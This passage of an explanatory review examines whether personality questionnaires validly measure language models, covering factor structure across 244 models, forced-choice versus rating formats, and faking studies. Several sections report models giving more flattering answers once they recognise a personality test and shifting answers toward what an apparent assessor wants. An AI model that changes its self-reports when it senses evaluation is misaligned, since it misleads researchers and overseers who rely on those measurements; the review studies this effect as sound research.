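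Researchers usually test invariance in stages, checking first that the same items belong to the same factors, then that the loadings are equal, and then that respondents with equal trait levels give equal average answers. If the factors differ, the later stages are pointless because scores with the same name measure different things in the two groups.

### The five factors in three older models

Sühr and colleagues did the early part of this check with the BFI-2, a 60-item revision of the Big Five Inventory. Each of their three models answered as 100 personas, once with each item asked separately and once with the earlier answers in the prompt. In a version without personas, they fixed the model's first answer and let it complete the rest. Without a persona or a fixed first answer, the models' answers varied too little for factor analysis.

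None of the models produced five clear groups of items in any version, and with the first answer fixed, Llama 2's items formed only two. In people, reverse-keyed items load on their factor with the opposite sign from positively keyed ones. GPT-4 showed this pattern to a limited extent, and the other two models did not.

The researchers then used confirmatory factor analysis, in which they specify in advance which items belong to which factor and test how well this structure fits the data. One measure, the comparative fit index, is 1 for a perfect fit and should be at least 0.95. For the full five-factor structure, it was between 0.24 and 0.58 for the language models with personas. It was also far too low for people, at 0.71, though that figure came from the 50-item questionnaire instead of the BFI-2.

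A more detailed version, with three subscales per trait, separates people and models better. The fit index was 0.90 for people but only 0.50 to 0.55 for GPT-4. Adding a factor for acquiescence made the fit for people acceptable or nearly so. For the language models, this last version did not converge, meaning that the software found no stable solution, perhaps partly because 100 respondents are few for 60 items. *Plausible but Not Valid* reports similar trouble with factor models on short scales and partly attributes it to sample size. The missing groups of items are better evidence against the five factors than the failure to converge.

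Average alpha was between 0.85 and 0.94 for Llama 2 and between 0.90 and 0.92 for GPT-4, compared with 0.87 for people. Sühr and colleagues argue that these figures don't measure reliability when the factor model behind them doesn't fit. It's also unclear how acquiescence, the tendency to agree with items regardless of their content, affected them. The BFI-2 has equal numbers of positively keyed and reverse-keyed items, so constant agreement raises alpha if researchers calculate it from the raw answers and lowers it if they reverse-score the reverse-keyed items first.

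*Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (2022) had already found hints of a simpler structure in how 18 older language models associate personality adjectives. The correlations between adjectives mostly had the same direction as in people's ratings but were much stronger. Neuroticism and intellect (roughly, openness) did not appear as separate components in any of the models, and both resembled the first component most. These results concern what the models had learned about words, so they don't show how a model would describe itself.

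### The study of 244 models

Testing whether the Big Five describe differences between models requires many models answering as themselves, so three models with personas aren't enough. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), who also wrote *LLMs Aren't Human*, ran the largest test so far. In *Personality Without Persons?*, they gave a Big Five inventory to 244 models from 49 families, such as the Llama series.

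The researchers first checked the content validity of five inventories, meaning how relevant the items are to the trait in the respondents being tested. The original items, written for people, were not sufficiently valid, but items adapted for language models could be. The researchers then used the inventory that performed best.

Choosing the inventory this way strengthens the rest of the study, because its negative results can't all be attributed to items that don't apply to language models, such as questions about parties. But relevant items don't guarantee good measurement. In the study by Tosato and colleagues, items rewritten for language models were no more stable than the originals.

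Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores. If the other 97% were independent noise, the reliability of an average over $n$ answers would be

$$\frac{0.03n}{1+0.03(n-1)}$$

which is 0.24 for ten answers and 0.76 for a hundred. A ranking from one short test would be nearly worthless, but a long or repeated test could still distinguish the models.

The meaning of the 3% also depends on what the total includes. If it includes differences between traits, and nearly all models score high on agreeableness and low on neuroticism, this shared profile makes the total larger and the models' share smaller, without making it harder to compare two models on agreeableness. The figure is therefore good evidence that models have similar profiles, but weaker evidence that their remaining differences can't be measured.

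In the factor analysis, four of the five traits merged into a single factor, with correlations of at least 0.92. Two scores that correlate at 0.92 share 85% of their variance, so once a researcher knows one of the four, the other three add little. Serapio-García and colleagues found average correlations of about 0.4 between traits in their best models, but those models were answering as characters with assigned biographies.

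Zierahn and colleagues also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found evidence that alignment training (the training that makes a model helpful and well-behaved) moves scores towards the socially desirable end. This could explain the collapse. If training makes some models more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic than others, these traits will correlate across models. A correlation of 0.92 would require the variance that the scales share to be 11.5 times the variance specific to each. A tendency to agree with items regardless of their content could have a similar effect, but only on an inventory with unequal numbers of positively keyed and reverse-keyed items.

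This can be true even if Meyer and colleagues are right that most differences between models come from a response tendency unrelated to content. Their method counts a preference for desirable answers as part of the trait, not that tendency, because the preference raises agreement with "I keep my cool" and lowers agreement with "I worry about things". But they tested only instruction-tuned models, so if training had shifted all of them by the same amount, the shift would not appear in the differences between them. Still, their models mostly scored near the midpoint of each trait, which suggests that the shift was small in that group.

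### Objections to these conclusions

Related models don't give independent answers. Two Llama models of different sizes, for example, may share much of their training data, and the 244 models in the largest study average about five per family. Meyer and colleagues still count each size as a separate respondent because each is trained separately.

The overlap makes the results less precise, but correcting for it probably would not restore the five factors. In the worst case, all members of a family would give the same answers, and the 244 models would count as only 49. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.92 would then run from 0.86 to 0.95, still far above the weak correlations between traits in people. Even if the 56 models counted as only 20 independent ones, the lowest of the five correlations reported by Meyer and colleagues, 0.61, would have an interval from 0.23 to 0.83,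 entirely above zero. A few large families alone could also distort a correlation. Repeating the analysis with one average profile per family would show whether they do.

Another objection is that language models may have stable traits that the Big Five don't describe. Sühr and colleagues accept this possibility. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* derives its factors from items written for models. Meyer and colleagues point to a method that has models judge more than 100,000 words and separates each model's particular judgements from its general lean. The possibility of other traits is a good reason to build new tests, but it doesn't make the existing scores valid. New tests also need opposing items, because a lean can produce a convincing factor from any set of items that all point in the same direction.

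The answers can still contain information even if they don't fit the human structure. In the imaginary group of models whose four items all correlate at 0.6, adding them up gives a score with an alpha of 0.86. That score distinguishes the models well, although "extraversion" and "conscientiousness" would be the wrong names for it. With real models, Shao and colleagues could often identify the model just from which questions it had left unanswered. A developer could therefore use an inventory to detect that an update had changed a model's answers, without knowing which trait, if any, had changed.

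## Models that recognise a personality test and answer more favourably

A balanced questionnaire cancels out a general tendency to agree, but not a preference for flattering answers. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) looked for this preference by varying how many Big Five questions a model saw at once. A model that sees twenty questions has much more evidence that it is taking a personality test than a model that sees one. The preprint appeared in May 2024, and *PNAS Nexus* published the study that December.

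### One question or twenty

The questionnaire has 100 items, which the model rates from 1 to 5. Salecha and colleagues divided it into batches of 1 to 20 items and sent each batch in a new session, so the model couldn't see earlier batches. They ran each condition 30 times. The table shows GPT-4's results, with the change also given in human standard deviations (the standard deviation of people's scores on the trait).

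| Trait | One question at a time | Twenty at a time | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | -1.11 |

Scores rose on four traits and fell on neuroticism, the only one on which people prefer a low score. The average change of 1.20 standard deviations would take an average person to about the 88th percentile. In a Stanford HAI interview, *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), Salecha compares the effect to talking to an average person who, after five questions, is suddenly in the 90th percentile for extraversion. This slightly overstates the effect, since GPT-4's change in extraversion would take an average person only to the 81st percentile, even with twenty questions.

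For the comparison between models, the researchers used batches of one and ten. The average change was 1.06 standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3 70B, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.48 for GPT-3.5, 0.37 for OpenAI's older text-davinci-002, 0.36 for PaLM 2, 0.29 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.18 for Llama 2 70B. They conclude that larger and newer models are more biased. This is true within each company's models but not between companies, because Claude 3 Haiku is newer than text-davinci-002 and changed less. (The paper dates all the experiments to late 2023, which can't be right for a Claude 3 Opus version from February 2024.)

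The scores for single questions were close to 3, the midpoint of the scale, so GPT-4 may just have given more neutral answers when it had no context. If it had answered 3 to a fixed share of the isolated items and otherwise kept the same profile, every trait's distance from 3 would have grown by the same factor. But the distance grew 2.2 times for agreeableness and 4.8 times for conscientiousness, and extraversion started at exactly 3, so no factor could explain its change. A roughly equal shift of 0.7 to 1.0 points on all five traits fits the data better.

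### Separating desirability from agreement

The shift towards favourable answers was about the same whether the researchers shuffled all the items, shuffled them within each trait or kept the original order. It persisted at temperatures from 0 to 1.2. Paraphrased items produced a similar shift, so it doesn't depend on the model having memorised the exact wording.

To test for acquiescence, Salecha and colleagues gave GPT-4 one version of the questionnaire with only positively keyed items and another with only reverse-keyed items, which they wrote by adding negations. Suppose that seeing more questions moves each trait by $d$ towards its desirable end and also raises every raw answer by $a$. With only positively keyed items, $a$ raises all five trait scores. This is the desirable direction for four traits and the undesirable one for neuroticism, so the average shifts are

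$$\text{all positively keyed: } d+\frac{4a-a}{5}=d+0.6a,\qquad \text{all reverse-keyed: } d-0.6a$$

If GPT-4 were only tending to agree with items, with no desirability effect ($d=0$), its scores on the two versions would shift by equal amounts in opposite directions. Its scores shifted towards the desirable end in both versions, by 1.15 and 0.54 human standard deviations. Half the sum of these shifts gives a desirability effect of about 0.85, and half the difference gives an agreement effect of about 0.31.

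This is only a rough estimate. The original questionnaire mixes both kinds of item, so its shift should lie between the other two, but it was the largest of the three at 1.22. The negations may have caused this. Shu and colleagues found that many models handle negated statements badly. If GPT-4 misread about 27% of the negated items and answered them in the wrong direction, its shift would fall from 1.15 to 0.54 even without acquiescence. Either way, acquiescence can't account for the whole effect.

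### What the models recognised

Salecha and colleagues also asked the models where the questions came from. Given five randomly chosen questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time, PaLM 2 55% of the time and GPT-3.5 45% of the time. The models whose answers shifted most were among those that identified the survey most often. But a model that can identify the survey when asked may not have used that knowledge while answering it.

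Another experiment gives better evidence. Telling GPT-4 that a single question came from a Big Five personality survey made its answers more flattering by about as much as asking it five unlabelled questions together. A longer prompt can't explain that result, and neither can the influence of earlier answers, which a model can see when it answers twenty questions in one reply. It would still be worth checking whether the first answer in a batch of twenty is more flattering than the answer to the same question asked alone.

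The experiment shows that GPT-4 recognised the test from the prompt rather than by recalling particular items from training, because its stored knowledge was the same in every condition and only the number of visible questions changed. Recognising a personality test does require some knowledge from training, but the results for paraphrased items suggest that general familiarity is enough. This design can't show whether models have also memorised the items.

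A model shown only a single question may still recognise what it measures. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, showed models one item and the definition of one trait or value at a time, and asked whether the item measured it. On the 44-item Big Five Inventory, the models' average F1 score (a measure of accuracy that penalises both misses and false alarms) was 0.83 out of 1. An item's wording can make the trait obvious, as when an item about agreeableness contains the word "forgiving". The average was 0.09 for realistic user questions with possible replies, which human ratings had linked to the same traits and values.

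The researchers then rewrote the items to hide the trait. "Is talkative", for example, became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". After this change, the trait explained 24% of the variance in item scores, down from 49%. Grouping the items at random would explain about 9%. Some of the consistency between items on the same scale therefore seems to come from obvious wording. But the rewriting could also have changed what the items measure, because someone can be talkative without talking for longer than everyone else.

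Batch size also makes published scores harder to compare, because it can move a score by a full standard deviation. Meyer and colleagues asked each item in a new conversation and found trait scores near the midpoint, much like GPT-4's scores for single questions. Huang and colleagues presented 17 to 27 items at a time, so their GPT-3.5 scores probably include some of the shift. If a study doesn't report how many items it presented at a time, readers can't account for this effect.

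### Health questionnaires and newer models

The closest replication is O'Malley's *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (2026), in which four OpenAI models from 2024 answered questionnaires on anxiety, depression, alcohol and lifestyle. O'Malley told the models to imagine being a random member of the public, and gave them the questionnaires 100 times with each item in a separate request and 100 times with the whole questionnaire in one prompt.

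The models gave significantly healthier answers when shown the whole questionnaire in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire. GPT-4o mini's depression score fell from 17.5 to 5.6, a drop of 3.4 human standard deviations. The two exceptions were both on alcohol, where GPT-4o's answers barely changed and GPT-4o mini reported more drinking. O'Malley thinks the simplest explanation is that the models recognised the test, but accepts that a longer prompt or a more clinical tone could also contribute.

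The published population averages suggest another possibility.

| Questionnaire | Model averages, single items | Model averages, whole questionnaire | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (0 to 21) | 13.0 to 15.8 | 7.6 to 10.1 | About 3 |
| Depression (0 to 27) | 13.5 to 17.5 | 5.6 to 11.2 | About 3 |
| Alcohol, GPT-4o models | 2.5 to 3.0 | 2.7 to 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Alcohol, o1 models | 11.7 to 13.1 | 7.2 to 10.3 | 3.8 |
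| Lifestyle (higher is healthier) | 59.6 to 64.4 | 70.8 to 75.2 | 73.9 |

All 14 significant shifts towards healthier answers also brought the model closer to the population average. The models were supposed to play an ordinary person, and most people aren't moderately to severely depressed, so seeing the whole questionnaire may have helped them play the part better. O'Malley uses the averages only as a rough guide, because they come from particular samples and the prompt didn't specify an age or a country, but the gaps are large.

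This explanation works less well for the Big Five. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gives human averages from a different Big Five questionnaire: 3.98 for openness, 3.55 for conscientiousness, 3.18 for extraversion, 3.66 for agreeableness and 3.04 for neuroticism. On every trait except openness, GPT-4 scored closer to these averages when it answered questions one at a time than when it answered them in batches of twenty. More context made GPT-4's answers less like an average person's, so the case that it was giving flattering answers is stronger in the personality data than in the health data.

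No one appears to have published the batch-size experiment with models released in 2025 or 2026, but newer models still get flattering scores. In *Effects of personality steering*, GPT-5 scored 1.6 human standard deviations above the human mean on conscientiousness, 1.1 above on openness, 0.8 above on agreeableness and 1.1 below on neuroticism, with average extraversion. Without a comparison between batch sizes, we can't tell how much recognising the test contributed to these scores. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, found large desirability effects on rating scales in nine models, and reduced them with forced choice between equally desirable statements.

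### Faking good and faking bad

Personnel psychologists have long studied how job applicants distort their answers. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, September 2026) applies their methods to language models. The study measured the Dark Triad of narcissism, Machiavellianism (a manipulative, calculating attitude) and psychopathy (impulsiveness and lack of empathy). It tested DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4.1, Gemma 3 27B, Grok 4.3, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen 2.5 72B.

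The items come from TRAIT, a test that turns questionnaire statements into everyday situations. There are roughly 1,000 items per trait. Each item offers four responses, two of which express the trait, and the score is the percentage of items on which the model picks one of those two. In the baseline condition, the prompt included a promise that the answers were private and that nobody would judge them. In the other four conditions, the prompt described an assessment with consequences.

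- For faking good, the model was applying for a job at a psychological treatment centre, or facing a court that would decide on its readiness for release.
- For faking bad, the model was applying for a leadership position that involved decisions harmful to employees, or facing a forensic evaluation in which signs of impairment could lead to treatment instead of punishment.

None of these prompts told the model how to answer. In the fake-good conditions, most models scored below their baselines on Machiavellianism and narcissism, more consistently for the job than for the court. All seven scored lower on psychopathy for the job, though several had little room to drop because their baselines were close to zero. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemma 3 scored slightly higher on psychopathy for the court. In the fake-bad conditions, most models scored higher on Machiavellianism and narcissism for the leadership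 job, but results for the forensic evaluation were mixed.

Popa and colleagues then repeated the fake-bad conditions with explicit instructions, such as to project a "ruthless strategic profile". For the leadership job, most models' Machiavellianism and narcissism scores rose by more than 70 percentage points. The increases for the forensic evaluation were smaller but substantial. In that condition, GPT-4.1 gave no valid answer to between 37% and 61% of the items, so its scores there reflect only the rest.

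The percentage-point changes are more informative than the study's other measure of effect size, a directional index. If $n_{01}$ items switch from a low-trait to a high-trait answer and $n_{10}$ switch the other way, the index simplifies to

$$Q_M=\frac{n_{01}-n_{10}}{n_{01}+n_{10}+1}$$

The index ignores items that didn't change. If 10 of 1,000 items switch, all upwards, the index is 0.91, although the score rises by only one percentage point. If 700 switch upwards and 50 downwards, the score rises by 65 percentage points, but the index is only 0.87. An index near 1 means that the changes had a consistent direction, but it doesn't measure how many items changed.

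The explicit instructions mainly show that models can play a ruthless manager when told to, which is unsurprising given that Serapio-García and colleagues could also set traits by prompt. The implicit conditions are more interesting, but they changed both the situation and the incentive. A model might choose harsher responses because the prompt is about restructuring a company, even if it isn't trying to impress anyone. Adding a promise of privacy to the same job description would separate the effect of the situation from that of the incentive. Popa and colleagues also used only one wording per condition, and small changes of wording can affect scores.

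The study shows that the direction of the change can depend on what the assessor seems to want. A fixed habit of giving nicer answers when judged would not explain the higher scores for the leadership job. Because the prompts announced the assessment, the study doesn't test whether models recognise one from the questions.

### Preference training or imitation

Chat models learn first from human text, then usually from people's judgements of which replies are better. Either stage could lead a model to describe itself favourably. It may imitate people, who present themselves favourably in questionnaires and elsewhere, or people may have rewarded it for sounding friendly, calm and competent. Johannes Eichstaedt, one of Salecha's co-authors, told Stanford HAI that he suspects both. He also said that nobody had trained the models to answer personality surveys in a particular way. Salecha said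 the effect was hard to attribute to one stage of training.

If imitation is responsible, base models should already describe themselves more favourably when they see more questions. The shift should be absent or much smaller before preference training if that training is responsible. Researchers have compared base and tuned models, but they have not measured this shift.

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave the Big Five Inventory and a self-regulation questionnaire to six base models and their tuned versions. The tuned models scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher on openness, half a standard deviation higher on agreeableness and one standard deviation lower on neuroticism. Extraversion and conscientiousness did not differ significantly. The conscientiousness result is odd if tuning produces a general preference for desirable answers, since conscientiousness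 shifted most in GPT-4. The statistical method may partly explain it, because each trait was tested while holding the others constant, which could miss an increase in conscientiousness that accompanied an increase in self-regulation. "Tuned" also covers several kinds of training, some of which don't use human preferences.

Song and colleagues come closer to testing recognition. They compared four pairs of base and tuned models on a 40-item values questionnaire. Tuning raised the share of variance explained by the target value from 42% to 61%, but when the items were rewritten to hide the value, the share was 45% both before and after tuning. Tuning seems to strengthen the response to values the model can easily recognise. The difference had the same direction in all four pairs, but with so few pairs the p-value could not fall below 0.0625. The Big Five items showed no consistent pattern.

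Some evidence from opinion surveys counts against the idea that models answer favourably only because they imitate people. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) had three models simulate respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies, and all three chose desirable answers more often than the real respondents did. Those respondents were presumably already flattering themselves, so a perfect imitation would have matched their answers. However, models learn from far more than survey answers, and people may flatter themselves even more in job applications and online profiles. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) found that Llama 2 chat models were less sensitive than their base versions to wording changes that bias people's answers. Preference training therefore doesn't make models more human in every respect, though these biases come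 from how a question is worded rather than from how good an answer looks.

A chat model trained to be patient and helpful may also score high on agreeableness because it is correctly describing its usual output. Salecha and colleagues show that GPT-4's scores with one question and with twenty can't both be right, but they don't show which is closer to the truth.

Another possibility is that a model shown a whole questionnaire becomes more willing to answer as if it had human experiences. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) found that one component explained 47.1% of the variance in models' scores across 45 questionnaires, and linked that component to both this willingness and social desirability. But greater willingness alone should make a model report more worry, whereas GPT-4's neuroticism score fell.

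The most direct test would be to repeat the batch-size experiment on one model at each stage of its training. Researchers could also vary base models' training text, as *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) does before giving them TRAIT, to see whether the shift depends on it. Han and colleagues found that base models can complete a questionnaire, but their answers vary more than those of tuned models, so 30 runs per batch size might not be enough.

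## Forced choice against rating scales in the first comparisons

Personnel psychologists have long hoped that forced choice would make personality tests harder to fake, and for people it helps somewhat. In *Reconsidering Forced-Choice Item Formats for Applicant Personality Assessment*, Christiansen, Burns and Montgomery (2005) had people answer as if they were applying for a job. Participants could distort their answers in both formats, but the forced-choice items were better indicators of personality and less related to socially desirable responding.

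Early comparisons of forced choice and rating scales on language models include one in which chatbots tried to get a job and one in which models described themselves.

### Four chatbots apply for a job

Phillips and Robie (2023), in *Can a computer outfake a human?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Jasper (a commercial writing assistant) and Google's Bard. They gave each chatbot a job description and told it to answer two personality tests in the way that best suited the job. Respondents rated how well each behaviour described them on a scale of agreement in one test, and chose between several behaviours in the other. Phillips and Robie compared the chatbots with students who had taken the tests earlier, also with instructions to fake.

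Most of the chatbots matched or beat the students on the rating scale, and most did worse on forced choice. GPT-4 was the best of the four on both tests. Phillips and Robie report that, on average, it faked better than 99.6% of the students on the rating scale and 91.8% on the forced-choice test. If the students' scores were roughly normal, GPT-4 scored 2.7 standard deviations above the average student on the rating scale and 1.4 above on the forced-choice test.

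In Canadian HR Reporter's *Do hiring managers have to worry about faked personality tests?*, Phillips puts GPT-4 at the 85th percentile for extraversion and the 98th for conscientiousness, without naming the test format. The two figures average 91.5, so they probably come from the forced-choice test. A test with these two results would need to measure more than 40 traits to average 99.6.

GPT-4's advantage over the students was therefore smaller with forced choice. This doesn't show how well the format resisted faking, because the students were faking too. If forced choice had made faking equally hard for both, GPT-4's percentile could have stayed at 99.6. Measuring the resistance directly would require each chatbot's scores in both formats, with and without the job description.

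Hogrefe's *Faking Personality Assessment*, a review by a test publisher with a commercial interest in the subject, adds that the chatbots' answers fitted the job less precisely when the researchers reset the model before each item. This resembles the batch-size effect that Salecha and colleagues found a year later. The review also describes a 2024 follow-up in which forced choice between whole phrases was again harder for both people and models to fake, and the models had difficulty with the trait of integrity.

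Later results were less favourable to the chatbots. In *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?*, Robie, Phillips and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments, each comparing 100 working adults with 100 runs of ChatGPT. Without coaching on the test's faking-detection measures, ChatGPT did not consistently outperform people. This may be because working adults know better than students what employers want. The four chatbots from 2023 are long out of date, so their ranking is now mostly of historical interest.

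### Six models describe themselves

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, compared the formats on six models. They ran Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4-9B on their own hardware and accessed DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo online. All the statements came from the IPIP-NEO-120, a shorter version of the IPIP-NEO with 24 items per trait. For the rating scale, the models saw one statement at a time and rated from 1 to 7 how similar it was to their nature as an AI language model. The researchers repeated this ten times in random order.

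To build the forced-choice tests, the researchers had the six models rate the social desirability of every statement from 1 to 10 and took the median. They sorted the 120 statements into 40 groups of three, each covering three different traits, with desirability ratings within two points of one another. Each model ranked the three statements in a group from most to least similar to itself. Because the researchers presented each group in all six possible orders and built five tests with different groupings, a full run took 40 × 6 × 5 = 1,200 requests per model.

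A positively keyed statement earns its trait +1 for first place, 0 for second and -1 for third. The signs are reversed for a reverse-keyed statement. The researchers averaged the scores over the six orders and the five tests.

In both formats the models scored high on conscientiousness and agreeableness, moderately on openness, and lower on neuroticism and extraversion. Extraversion was much lower with forced choice than on the rating scale. Li and colleagues think the forced-choice score is closer to what the models are really like, because a language model has no need for parties or friends.

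The scoring could produce the same result. Positively keyed statements are mostly flattering for every trait except neuroticism, where the reverse-keyed ones are. Since the researchers matched statements on desirability, most groups should contain three flattering statements or three unflattering ones. The points for the three places always add up to zero, so if no group mixes the two kinds, every model's scores must satisfy

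$$O+C+E+A-N=0$$

where the letters stand for the five traits. Some statements are close to neutral, so the equation is only approximate, but it makes the scores nearly ipsative. A model with high conscientiousness, high agreeableness and low neuroticism has to score low on extraversion or openness to compensate, even if it would have rated itself favourably on all five.

The groups of unflattering statements cause another difficulty. Of the 120 statements, 65 are keyed to the less attractive end of a trait, so in about half the groups the model must choose which of three faults is most like it. The instructions define first place as "Very similar to me". When a model refused or ranked all three equally, the researchers asked again until it complied, which they admit may make the answers less authentic.

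### Two different consistency figures

Li and colleagues report a consistency index for each format, and the index is higher with forced choice for five of the six models. The last column of the table shows the rating-scale index converted back into points on the seven-point scale.

| Model | Forced-choice index | Rating-scale index | Average gap between positively keyed and reverse-keyed items, after reversal |
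|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.33 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.86 | 0.78 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.73 | 1.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.90 | 0.67 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 2.1 |

The two indices measure different things. The rating-scale index is 1 minus a seventh of the gap in the last column, so it falls when a model agrees with both of two opposing statements or disagrees with both. A model might, for instance, reject both "Make friends easily" and "Prefer to be alone" as inapplicable to an AI. The forced-choice index takes each pair of statements in a group and gives the share of the six orders in which the model ranked the pair in its more usual way, so a model that always ranked the statements alphabetically would score 1.

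On the forced-choice index, a model that ranks purely by position scores the minimum of 0.5, and one that guesses scores about 0.66. If GLM-4-9B had a settled preference for some pairs and guessed on the rest, its index of 0.78 would mean it had settled preferences for only 37% of the pairs. For DeepSeek-V3 the figure would be 79%.

A fair comparison would apply the same check to both formats. The researchers could have scored each trait twice from the forced-choice answers, once using its positively keyed statements and once using its reverse-keyed ones, and checked whether the two scores agreed.

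The evidence is similarly incomplete for the abstract's claim that forced choice is less influenced by temperature than rating scales. The experiment varied the temperature, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, only for forced choice, and collected all the ratings at temperature 0. Under forced choice, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 hardly changed, while Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4-9B became less consistent above 0.7. It is unknown whether the models' ratings would have changed more.

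### Faking for a job and describing oneself

An applicant for a bookkeeping job who must choose between "I keep accurate records" and "I cheer people up" can tell which answer the employer wants, even if most people consider the two equally admirable. *Spotting the "Ideal" Personality Response*, a study of how far 436 people agreed on the ideal answer, therefore varied the job as well as how closely the statements were matched. Hogrefe describes forced-choice tests as a choice between equally desirable statements, but to prevent applicants from tailoring their answers to a job, the statements would have to be equally desirable for that job.

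GPT-4's high scores in that situation measure its skill at working out what the employer wanted and recognising which statements expressed it. They don't show how GPT-4 would answer if nobody had asked it to fake.

Li and colleagues didn't give their models a job or tell them to impress anyone. The models therefore had no target profile to match, and a flattering score could be accurate. This means the results don't show that forced choice would stop an applicant from cheating. The job experiment, in turn, isn't evidence that forced-choice self-descriptions are faked.

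### Separation between models

Li and colleagues argue mainly that forced choice better captures the differences between models, but in their own example it made a difference smaller. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores were far from the other models' on the rating scale and closer with forced choice, which they also count as an advantage of forced choice. They suggest that the rating-scale prompt may have introduced error, but if so, the greater separation was a fault in that case.

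Forced choice separated the traits within a single model more clearly than the rating scale did. Conscientiousness and agreeableness were nearly equal on the rating scale, but most models ranked conscientiousness clearly higher when they had to choose. A ranking without ties tends to separate traits even when the preference is slight. Trait scores can also run from -24 to 24 in one format and from 1 to 7 in the other, so a wider spread on a graph means little until it is divided by the noise.

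Even a proper comparison of that kind would not settle which format measures personality better. Suppose a model's score is the sum of a trait, a stable response habit unrelated to the trait, and random noise, all independent. The variance across models is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score})=\sigma_T^2+\sigma_H^2+\sigma_E^2$$

where $T$ is the trait, $H$ the habit and $E$ the noise. Separation depends on the trait and the habit together. If the three variances are 4, 2 and 4 in one format, stable differences between models make up 60% of the total and the trait makes up 40%. If they are 2, 7 and 1 in another, the stable share rises to 90% while the trait's share falls to 20%. The second format separates the models far better and measures the trait half as well.

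Position preferences are one such habit. If the statements were in a fixed order, these preferences would give different models repeatable but meaningless profiles. Li and colleagues prevented this by using all six orders, so a model that ranked only by position would score zero on every trait. But a weaker position preference still affects scores. Suppose two models have the same preferences among the statements, but one always follows them while the other ranks by position in half the groups. If the first scores 8 on conscientiousness, the second will score about 4, and the difference will reflect only their sensitivity to position.

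Changing the order of the statements doesn't remove biases that depend on the statements themselves, such as a preference for shorter ones. If the extraversion statement were always the shortest in its group, a model that ranks shorter statements first would score 18 - 6 = 12 on extraversion, because 18 of the 24 extraversion items are positively keyed and 6 are reverse-keyed. A model that ranks longer statements first would score -12. Both would have a perfect consistency index, but their scores wouldn't measure extraversion. Regrouping the statements helps only if it changes which one is shortest.

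Meyer and colleagues found the same problem on rating scales, where a consistent tendency to give high or low answers produced excellent alphas on tests with few reverse-keyed items. It's also possible that models really are much alike, since differences between the 244 models accounted for only 3% of the variance. If so, a good test should give them similar scores, and a format that spreads their scores out would be misleading.

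Better evidence would come from differences between models that persist when the wording and format change, and that also appear in the models' behavior. GPT-3.5 Turbo's position relative to the other five models changed when the format did.

### How close the matching was, and what to compare it with

Li and colleagues' rule is loose, since it allows desirability ratings within a group to differ by two points on a ten-point scale. Kilmann and Thomas paired statements whose average ratings differed by a few hundredths of a point on a nine-point scale, and some desirability bias remained. A group of statements rated 6, 7 and 8 meets Li and colleagues' rule, but a model that ranked statements only by desirability would rank them 8, 7, 6 regardless of the order in which they were presented, and would appear perfectly consistent. If conscientiousness statements tended to be slightly more desirable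 than the agreeableness statements grouped with them, this alone could explain why conscientiousness ranked higher.

The data to test this already exist. Li and colleagues could correlate the difference in desirability within each pair with how often each model chose the first statement, as Kilmann and Thomas did for people. They could also do this separately for each model, since the median of six models' ratings may not match any one model's ratings. This check matters more for the other five languages of the forced-choice test, because the Thomas-Kilmann translations show that matching can fail in a new language. Okada and colleagues later matched statements explicitly and used a latent-trait model instead of simple rank points.

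Scoring could also affect the job experiment. If raising one trait's score in a forced-choice test lowers another's, an applicant can't score highest on every trait. GPT-4's lower percentile for extraversion might then be a trade-off for its very high percentile for conscientiousness, and a sensible one for many jobs.

Neither experiment had a true profile to compare the scores with. The job description gave the chatbots an ideal to aim at, not an accurate description of GPT-4. Li and colleagues did not ask the models to reflect on their finished profiles or have another model judge the personality shown in their writing. These checks would have been imperfect, since a model can repeat a mistake when it reviews its own answers, and a judge may share the preferences of the model it judges. A researcher can get a firmer standard by assigning the model a character with known trait levels and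 testing which format recovers those levels more accurately.

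## A desirability-matched Big Five inventory tested on nine models

Okada and colleagues applied this standard to nine models in a study first posted in February 2026 and later revised. They assigned each model 50 characters with known trait levels and had it answer as each character twice, once honestly and once while faking. They compared a format that used ordinary ratings with one that used pairs of equally desirable statements. The models, all from 2025, were GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite from Google, and Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic.

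### Rating and pairing the statements

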